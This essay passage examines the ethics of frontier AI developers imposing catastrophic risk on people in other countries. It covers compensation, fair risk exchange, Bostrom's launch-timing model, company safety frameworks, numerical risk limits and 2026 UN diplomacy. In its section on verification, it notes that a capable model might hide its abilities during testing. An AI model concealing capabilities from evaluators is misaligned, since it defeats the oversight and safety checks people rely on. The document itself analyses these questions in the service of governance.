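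Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to what Finneron-Burns and Frick assume about merely possible people. Such an objection could draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that starting to exist can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been bad for her. If so, possible people may have something at stake. But a contractualist who gave every possible person a complaint would have to explain why couples who choose not to have children do no wrong.

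Even if future people have claims, Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that those claims may be weak. Her argument is directed at longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is often the most important thing people can do. Suppose a research programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the same money would certainly save a child from malaria. Longtermists can add up tiny gains for trillions of future people and choose the research. Someone who refuses to add up tiny claims has to compare the child's life with a one in a million gain for one future person, and would save the child. Curran finds that future people's claims are weak on both the ex ante and the ex post reading. She assumes only that any one intervention is very unlikely to help any particular future person, not that future lives matter less.

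Her argument also applies to people now alive, since each of the 8 billion has only a weak claim against a one in a million risk. But it is about helping people, and most people think endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. A company that creates a risk of extinction therefore needs a stronger justification than a donor who decides not to reduce one.

People now alive could also complain about more than their own deaths. In case A, a mother in Nairobi who dies probably leaves living children behind. In case B, her children would die too, and her language and anything she had hoped to pass on would be lost. But if she has three children, the chance that at least one of the four of them dies is about four times as high in case A as in case B, and the survivors would grieve. Parents could reasonably disagree about which case is worse, so the two cases offer "the same prospects"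 only to someone who cares about nothing but her own survival.

Scanlon meant contractualism to cover what people owe to each other, which he thought was only part of morality. So a contractualist can accept that the end of civilisation could be a terrible loss without being a wrong to anyone in particular. Such a loss would give developer states a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it would not by itself give people in Lima a special claim, because it would matter equally to an impartial observer in California.

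### Nobody left to pay or to receive

Compensation separates the two cases more clearly. Endörfer compares two schemes for the people under the flight path. In one, anyone hit by debris receives $500,000, which he assumes is enough to make up for the injury. In the other, everyone receives $0.50 in advance and the injured get nothing more. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, so the first scheme also pays $0.50 per person on average, and a risk-neutral person has no reason beforehand to prefer either. If the advance payment rises to $1, she should prefer the second scheme.

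After Jeb loses his arm, it would be callous to tell him that his dollar has settled the matter. Endörfer considers this a serious objection to the ex ante reading. Its defenders could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever he accepted beforehand. Endörfer answers that such help is either modest or generous. If people owe Jeb only a lift to hospital, they still leave him much worse off than he needs to be. If they owe him help worth $500,000, the ex post reading is far less strict than its critics say, because people could fly as long as they gave that help.

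But no payment can make up for death. On the ex post reading, Endörfer would generally forbid an activity that foreseeably kills people for a lesser benefit. He also thinks that those who would have to pay compensation can object if it is too expensive. If an AI system caused a pandemic that left 100 million survivors with injuries like Jeb's, they would be owed $50 trillion at $500,000 each, roughly 40% of what the world produces in a year. No AI company could pay that, and a government that promised to pay might be unable to after such a disaster.

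Endörfer's charge of callousness is much weaker in case B, because no one in Jeb's position would be left to turn away afterwards. But money paid in advance could not restore anything to people who all died soon after receiving it. It would mainly improve their lives in the more likely event that they survived.

Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* offers a way to treat case B as worse. She wanted a rule strict enough to prevent large catastrophes without stopping desirable progress, and considered two versions. One forbids imposing a risk of harm that would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. The other forbids imposing a risk of harm that could be repaired in theory but that no one could realistically repair. Extinction would break the first version, and the pandemic with 100 million injured survivors might break the second. Case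 A breaks neither as clearly, although each of its 8,000 deaths is irreparable for the person who dies and her family.

This approach has the advantage of focusing on the kind of loss, which is easier to know than the probability of an AI catastrophe. But a complete prohibition would run into the paralysis problem, so somebody would still have to choose a minimum probability for Hayenhjelm's rule.

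### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson, who doubted that informed consent could work for large groups, proposed a different test in 2003. He held that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. Drivers endanger a woman when she walks to work, but she may drive too, and vans bring her food. The risk to her is justified only if she benefits from the system, even when the benefits to all drivers exceed the harm to all pedestrians.

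Hansson allowed exchanges between different kinds of risks and benefits, since few people in a modern economy do the same things. A person exposed to a risk therefore doesn't have to impose the same kind of risk in return. A farmer near Nairobi who never trains a model could still have a fair place in a system that includes frontier AI, if the system gave her cheaper medicine or better harvests.

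Jeb does not get a fair exchange, because he receives only the danger. The farmer may get one, depending on what her position is compared with. Compared with a world with no AI at all, even a small benefit might be enough. Compared with a world that has the same AI but better tests and a wider distribution of the gains, she could be better off than before and still have an unfair share. The word "fair" in Hansson's test supports the second comparison, because a system in which one side takes most of the benefit and sets all the terms is not fair merely because the other side gains something.

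An average gain for Kenya would not satisfy the test either. If AI raised the country's income by 5% but a call-centre worker lost her job to it, she would bear the risk of catastrophe and have less to live on. Her government could correct this by sharing the gains with her, but American law could not require it to do so.

### The case that people now alive would gain

The poorest people exposed to the risk may also have the most to gain from AI. A woman in Nairobi who is dying of an untreatable cancer has a very strong complaint against any rule that delays a cure. On the ex ante reading, she can weigh her own almost certain death against a small risk to other people. On the ex post reading, Endörfer allows a risky activity if banning it would cause more deaths than allowing it. He uses this reasoning to defend letting ambulances ignore traffic lights, because they save more people than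 they kill.

The number of people who benefit could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If AI could produce treatments that prevented all these deaths, getting them one day sooner would save over 20 times as many people as the 8,000 who would die in case A.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this might justify. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy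 as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would still be 33%.

Since people could also wait for a safer system, Bostrom then calculates the best time to launch. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. In his basic model, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

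(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to people with different numbers of years left, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Risk at which waiting stops paying off | Best wait |
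|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | None |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 19%, another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But someone with 40 years left to live would also have about a 2% chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best date is earlier still. He would have developers move quickly until they can build such a system, then pause for a few months or years to study it before full release. His argument is a serious challenge to anyone who would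 demand a strict risk limit on behalf of the world's poor, since the poor might lose most from the delay.

Decker makes the argument more bluntly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, because they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures.

Development institutions also expect gains, though much smaller and more ordinary ones than Bostrom's. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), the World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade. In July the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade. The World Bank's projection depends on countries quickly improving their electricity supply, internet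 connections and skills, and the IMF's on "the right circumstances". The two projections also differ greatly in size, so the benefits are very uncertain too.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Bostrom's limit of 97% is sensitive to how people value the distant future. If they care 3% less about each successive year, which is his middle assumption, the limit falls to 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. An ordinary dislike of such gambles lowers the limit much less, to about 93% with the degree of caution he takes from health economics and without the 3% discount.

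Bostrom's model includes only people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for later work. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because attempts to pause AI could backfire. For example, a ban might push development into secret military projects.

A deeper problem is that life expectancy is an ex ante measure. Bostrom notes that his *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose superintelligence were certain to kill a random 97% of humanity and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. If people care only about expected years of life, nobody could reject this plan on the ex ante reading, but nearly 8 billion people could on the ex post reading. Most people would surely side with them, which suggests that better prospects for each person are not enough to justify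 an imposed risk.

### Gains that nobody has promised

Access to the benefits is also uncertain. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became standard treatment in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them had to wait until well into the 2000s. A company that cured ageing might likewise sell the treatment at a price few Kenyans could afford, or a government might keep it for its own citizens.

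Bostrom's argument can withstand a good deal of inequality in access because the possible gain, 1,400 years of life, is so large. If someone in Nairobi had only a 10% chance of getting the treatment, a launch would still raise her life expectancy at any risk below 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 25%, and with a 0.1% chance it would be about 3%. These limits assume that superintelligence can extend life that far, which nobody has shown.

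The gain estimated by the IMF would justify a much smaller risk. For someone who earns $1,600 a year, 4% is $64. If she values her own life at $10 million, that gain would justify an extra risk of death of at most one in 156,000 a year. Economists often infer the value of a life from what people can afford to pay for safety, which might give a figure of $160,000 for her. The $64 would then justify a risk of up to one in 2,500 a year, about 60 times higher. But the $160,000 figure reflects how little money she has, and it would be unfair to impose more danger on her for that reason, much as Shue argued about cuts in emissions.

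It is also unclear whether she needs a more dangerous system to receive the $64. Electricity, internet connections and training would help her use the models that already exist. The risk of a new frontier system should be weighed only against the additional gain that system would bring.

The patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses whether to have the operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, and he would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He thinks the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Neither Häggström nor Decker, who claims the opposite,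 offers a survey as support. A developer state that wanted to rely on people's preferences would have to find out what they are.

Some philosophers think that someone who takes a gamble on another person's behalf should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise choose cautiously. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses this argument. On this view, a surgeon who enjoys gambling should not operate on an unconscious patient merely because he would take the same chance himself. Operating may still be the cautious choice if the patient is dying, but it almost never is for a healthy 20-year-old. AI developers are gambling on behalf of both kinds of people, and they cannot take the risk for one group without imposing it on the other.

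Developer states could make the exchange fairer by guaranteeing in advance that poor countries would receive the medicines at a price they could afford. The farmer near Nairobi would then have a definite benefit to weigh against the danger. Without the guarantee, she bears the risk as soon as the system runs, while her share of the benefits depends on what companies and foreign governments decide later.

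## Setting a limit on catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2026

AI companies mostly decide how much risk the farmer near Nairobi bears and what she gets in return. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the dangers the company would test for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI published a similar framework the same year, and by 2025 twelve companies had one. These frameworks rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, rather than limits on how much risk it may pose.

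### What a capability threshold measures

OpenAI's first framework, as Häggström describes it, covered four dangerous abilities: hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting independently. The company rated a model from low to critical on each ability, and the highest of the four ratings became the model's overall rating.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so officials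 in other countries cannot tell whether the company would accept a yearly risk of one in 100 or one in ten million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was no more exact when he wrote, in an essay that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes, that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small".

Another of Anthropic's thresholds does contain a number. A company reaches it if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document about its newest model, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But Anthropic wrote the threshold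 and decided when it had reached it, and the number measures how fast AI is progressing, not how dangerous it is.

Companies have a good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test a model's knowledge of virology before anyone gets hurt, whereas nobody can directly observe the probability of a pandemic. But equally capable models can carry very different risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as how many people want to do harm. If one company offers its virology model only to vetted laboratories and another lets anyone download an equally capable one, both models have crossed the same threshold, but the second is much more dangerous.

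*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Some companies specified a level of severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company combined a level of severity with a maximum probability. None documented how it had chosen its tolerance for risk, and almost none had sought outside guidance.

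Stelling and colleagues judged what the companies had written, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Governments have nevertheless begun to rely on these documents. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the company still chooses what to promise in it.

### Rivals as the standard of comparison

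Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Using competitors' models is partly reasonable, because if anyone can already learn how to make a pathogen from a rival's model, keeping a second such model off the market will save few lives.

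But a baseline that moves with the market does not limit the total risk. Suppose companies allow themselves to release a model that is 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, and each new model becomes the next baseline. The accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases and is more than ten times as high after 25. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe.

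Competition has also changed what Anthropic promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

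This may be true of any single company, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It would prefer outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether each one's safety case is good enough. Such oversight would be better for the exposed populations than voluntary promises, though it would still leave open how much risk those bodies should allow.

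Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. People in Nairobi had no part in writing either the old rules or the new ones, though the new ones may well be stricter, since the monitoring that came with them uses about 20% more computing power.

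### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues. For risks between such limits, safety engineers generally expect an operator to keep reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit rather than the aircraft manufacturers. The chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

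Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk, thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ended with measuring the risk, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts made the final decision themselves. He still recommended limits for nuclear power, as Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. His upper bound was one death per 10,000 people per year, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. His design target was one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

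Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over from democratic institutions in deciding how much AI risk is acceptable. They focus mainly on military uses of AI, and they regard talk of existential risk as speculative and an excuse for weaker standards. Someone who takes extinction seriously can still accept their point about who should decide, since the public has more reason to want control over the limit when it could lose more.

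The nuclear figures can't be applied directly to AI, because they limit the risk to each individual, and a plant mainly endangers the people around it. If 10,000 people near a plant each faced a one in 10,000 risk of death per year, an average of one would die each year. If AI exposed all 8.2 billion people to the same risk, the average would be 820,000 deaths a year. Risk analysts therefore also consider societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people at once.

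### The Faust parameter and accumulating risk

In 2023 Scott Aaronson said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from AI development as a whole, a figure he called his "Faust parameter". That comes to 164 million expected deaths. He would accept this risk because AI might prevent other dangers that could also destroy humanity. If those dangers carried a 10% chance of extinction this century and AI would halve it, accepting a 2% risk from AI would lower the total risk to about 7%.

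Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk from a model is small before they release it.

As Häggström warned, the 2% cannot serve as a separate limit for each new model. If each release independently has a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is

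1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each release would have to stay below about one in 1,700.

The formula assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that all such systems are deadly and a 98% chance that none are. The first release would then show which is true, and later ones would add no risk. Reality is probably somewhere in between. New models resemble old ones, so years of safe use are some evidence that the next model will be safe. But each new model is meant to be more capable, and a new ability could bring a danger that earlier models did not have.

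### One limit for the whole world

A limit per release also depends on what counts as a release. A company could update its model every week, or use its most capable system internally for months before selling it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about internal use than about public releases. The farmer near Nairobi is in danger either way, so a limit that protects her has to cover the chance of a catastrophe in any given year from all the world's AI systems together. Someone then has to divide that limit among the developers.

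Aviation has a similar problem. At a limit of one failure of a particular kind per billion flight hours, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years. A fleet ten times as large would average one every two years, unless the regulator tightened the hourly limit.

If the world limit were one in 10,000 per year and ten developers had equal shares, each could impose a risk of one in 100,000. A developer with four systems in use would have to keep each one below about one in 400,000. If each of the ten treated the whole world limit as its own, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. Older systems, including models that people had downloaded and kept, would also use up part of the limit for as long as they remained dangerous. If an eleventh developer entered the market, the others would have to reduce their risk to keep the total within the limit.

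Governments would disagree about how to divide the permitted risk, just as they disagree about how much each country may emit under the 1.5°C limit on warming. Equal shares per company would reward a firm for splitting itself in two. Shares based on computing power would give American companies about three-quarters of the permitted risk. Shares based on population would give the United States 4%, China 17%, and countries that build few or no frontier systems 79%. Those countries could sell their shares or refuse to, which would give them leverage over the developer states. But a poor government might sell cheaply because it needed the money, and its citizens would bear the extra danger. Shue objected to unlimited trading in emissions for a similar reason.

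### Whose tolerance counts

People are also likely to disagree about the size of the world limit. Suppose the world's 8.2 billion people fall into three groups, with invented tolerances for the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. The first group, 21% of people, would accept a risk of one in 100. The second, 60%, would accept one in 10,000, and the third, 19%, would accept only one in a million. The first group is about as large as the American and Chinese populations combined, so the example can show what happens if developer states choose the limit alone.

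| Rule for choosing the limit | World limit per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit | Form of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first group decides | 1 in 100 | 82 million | No special claim for the other 79% |
| Arithmetic mean of everyone's tolerance | About 1 in 460 | About 18 million | A say, but the highest numbers count most |
| Median tolerance | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | A say, with an equal vote for each person |
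| The strictest group decides | 1 in a million | 8,200 | A veto |

In most years nobody would die under any of these rules. But if the first group's limit stayed in force for an 80-year lifetime and developers took all the risk it allowed, the chance of a catastrophe during that time would be about 55%. Under the median limit it would be 0.8%, and under the strictest limit 0.008%.

Averaging gives people who tolerate a high risk much more influence than people who want to be safe. The mean includes everyone's answer, but the first group accounts for 97% of it. If that group exaggerated and said one in ten, the limit would rise to about one in 47. If the strictest group said it would accept no risk, expected deaths would fall by only about 1,600 out of 18 million.

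The median is harder to manipulate. The first group cannot raise it by claiming to accept an even higher risk, because that group's answers are already above the median. If people prefer limits closer to their own, the median limit would also win a vote against either alternative. The second and third groups, with 79% of the votes, would choose it over one in 100, and the first and second groups, with 81%, would choose it over one in a million.

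Even so, almost 1.6 billion people in the strictest group would have to face 100 times the risk they tolerate. The strictest rule would protect them, but it would also let 19% of humanity overrule everyone else. If each person had a veto, one person who refused to accept any risk would reduce the limit to zero.

A claim to a risk limit does not depend on how people vote. A treaty could, for instance, cap the yearly risk at one in 100,000, even if most people would accept more. Under a claim to a remedy, the median could still be used as long as the people in the strictest group received something in return. A claim to information would not settle which rule to use, though people who did not know the risk could hardly give a sensible answer under any of them.

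In practice, tolerance for AI risk might not follow national borders. If Bostrom is right that people who are old, ill or poor should want advanced AI sooner, some of the people most tolerant of the risk may live in Nairobi and some of the least tolerant in California. The median rule would count both groups correctly, but a rule that gave each government one vote might not.

### Asking the public

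The tolerances in the example are invented because there is little direct evidence of how much catastrophic AI risk people would accept. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts how probable a catastrophe was, not what probability would be acceptable. Psychologists have asked the public about the value of human survival, including Schubert and colleagues (2019), who used samples from Britain and the United States. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) notes that the answers overlapped with experts' arguments in some contexts but depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. Results from two rich countries are also weak evidence of what people in Kenya or Peru would tolerate.

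Framing would matter at least as much in a survey about risk limits. An annual risk of one in 10,000, a lifetime risk of 0.8% and 820,000 expected deaths per year are all the same limit, but someone might accept the first and reject the third. Researchers would also have to tell people what benefits they could expect, and experts' estimates of those differ by large factors.

Panels could give people time to understand such questions. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for the public to help set thresholds through means such as panels of people from different sectors. Cremer and Kemp prefer deliberation to surveys alone, so that a wider range of people can judge which risks are worth taking. The result would depend on who chose the members. A panel of company staff, officials and campaigners could leave out the people with the least political influence, even if every organisation sent a delegate.

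A lottery would avoid this. Cremer and Kemp, borrowing from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, define an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw would be unlikely to produce. A panel of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would have about 40 Americans, 170 Chinese, seven Kenyans and four Peruvians. In the invented example, the panel's median would almost certainly be one in 10,000, the same as the world's. Seven people could not represent every view among Kenya's 56 million residents, but a survey of the frontier companies' safety teams would probably include no one who lives in Kenya.

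### Who defines the catastrophe

Limiting the probability of a catastrophe requires defining what counts as one. Cremer and Kemp object that a small elite has defined existential risk according to its own values. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that enhanced successors to humans could live better lives, that more happy lives make the world better, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Under an influential definition by Bostrom, existential catastrophes also include a permanent failure to reach the highest level of technology, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress.

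If a risk limit used Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban on superintelligence might violate it even though nobody died. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share the values behind such a definition. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views to which the second belief belongs. They also point out that the field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and relies heavily on very rich donors. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they think it is dangerous to base decisions about everyone's future on it.

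The simplest reply is to define catastrophe by losses that people with almost any values want to avoid, such as a million deaths within a year. A limit on mass death doesn't depend on assumptions about enhanced humans or life on other planets. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend studying catastrophes separately from the question of which future would be best. Häggström sees much merit in longtermism but now considers it an unnecessary detour, because AI might kill people who are already alive.

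Their objection still applies to the details. A threshold of one million deaths would not cover an event that killed everyone in the Maldives, where about half a million people live. Companies' lists of dangers also have gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks listed two to four areas to monitor without explaining the omissions, and none committed the company to a process for finding new kinds of danger. A panel that included Kenyans might add the collapse of mobile money, which people writing a list in San Francisco could easily omit. Wider participation would therefore improve the definition as well as the number.

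### Whether anyone can verify the number

A limit of one in 10,000 per year protects people only if someone can tell whether developers are keeping to it. No one can tell from experience alone, because even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to establish with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below the limit.

Mathematical proof of safety is out of reach as well. The guaranteed-safe framework of Dalrymple and colleagues depends on a verifier, but Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact methods become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Frontier models are far larger. Testing a model's behaviour is easier, but Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation the model will meet. A capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, so testers would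 have to trust the model in order to measure whether it is trustworthy.

Nuclear engineers solved part of this problem by breaking an accident into steps. They list the ways pumps, valves and operators can fail, estimate a probability for each, and combine the estimates. A study for the American nuclear regulator first did this on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why the method fits frontier AI poorly. A reactor has a limited set of parts and functions, whereas people use a general AI system for almost anything, and it may fail in ways that nobody has listed. The paper found no consensus on the best method.

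Levy and Perl offer a partial answer. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate from the system's answers to slightly altered inputs, without access to its internal workings. For small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, the test's results came within 1% of the exact answer. But the test covers random errors in a narrow task, such as automatic braking, and not deliberate attacks or a system that pursues its own goals. For catastrophic risk, the division of labour is more useful than the test, because it lets the public choose the limit even though engineers have to measure the failure rate.

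Another reply is that rough estimates are better than none if their assumptions are public. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a pathogen with a model's help. Each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, anyone who gets past them has a 1% chance of producing a working pathogen, and each working pathogen has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The yearly risk of a million deaths is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. If the company had overestimated its safeguards and the chance of getting past them were 10%, the risk would be about one in 1,000. A physicist in Lima could see which numbers mattered most and ask for the evidence behind them, even if she could not check every one.

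Such a calculation covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of, and it can make a guess look precise. Jackson and colleagues would therefore combine it with independent evaluation, disclosure, and institutions that keep the estimates up to date. A regulator could also set the limit well below what the public accepts, to leave room for mistakes. If people would tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 and the regulator thought the estimates could be ten times too low, it would set the limit at one in 100,000.

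A risk limit is hardest to apply when a developer cannot produce a credible estimate. Häggström wants the developer to have to prove that it meets the limit, but a strict limit might then stop frontier AI for years, and people who are ill today would lose any treatments it could have produced. If the regulator instead has to prove that the developer exceeds the limit, the limit may never stop anything. One compromise is to keep capability thresholds but derive them from a publicly chosen risk limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite several proposals of this kind, which use scenarios to work out what level of capability would push the risk above the limit. A company would then have to explain why its threshold kept the risk below the limit, and outsiders could challenge the explanation.

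Developers have taken a small step towards common thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI called for shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where to set the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

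## States without frontier AI ask for a say, 2023 to 2026

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that the risks were international, but the declaration was not binding and set no limit on those risks.

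At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They said they would define these with input from trusted actors, including their home governments (for OpenAI, the US government) where appropriate. They did not mention the governments of other countries that their models might harm.

Later summits paid more attention to investment and access. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

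Many countries had no part even in these loose arrangements. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The body proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every state, and the General Assembly created both in 2025.

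The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of its chairs, said beforehand that the concentration of developers in two countries left the others with many questions. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), he also said that developing countries feared AI would leave them too far behind to ever catch up. The other chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, pointed out that some countries still lacked reliable internet connections.

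The fear of being left behind by AI and the fear of being killed by it can call for opposite policies. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants the newest model in its clinics. A developer could release the model for anyone to download, so that no foreign company could later cut Kenya off. But the developer then couldn't withdraw the model if someone found that it helped people make pathogens. A rule against such releases would make Kenyans safer from misuse but more dependent on American companies.

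### What governments asked for in September 2026

On 14 September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter on frontier AI that no company should decide alone "which risks the world must accept". According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he also said that the few states hosting frontier companies have a particular obligation to make those companies act responsibly. He came close to supporting a special claim, but left open whether the US government could decide for the world if the companies could not.

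A week later, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The countries included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Germany and Canada. The leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Such an institution could give exposed states both information and a say. Under the present frameworks, a company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and Kenya may find out only later. The proposal might let Kenya join the discussions while governments still had time to respond. But the statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China, Britain and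 France did not sign it. The statement also leaves open what the states could do once they had met.

The next day, António Guterres told the General Assembly that AI development needed "responsible pacing". ITWeb reports that he asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers and cooperate on testing, as nuclear rivals had learned to do during the Cold War. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing the risk, with independent oversight.

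At the Security Council on 23 September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke at the same session. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the executives asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

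| Who asked | About dangerous systems | About access and development |
|---|---|---|
| The 22 leaders | Tests before release, outside evaluators, shared incident reports | Expertise in every region and no wider gap in access |
| Guterres | Slower development and independent oversight | Benefits for developing countries |
| Türk | Compulsory incident reports and checks on what models can do | Protection of rights such as food and health |
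| DR Congo | A part in shaping standards | No repeat of past economic imbalances |
| Belize | Protection for critical systems | Wider access to knowledge and less dependence |

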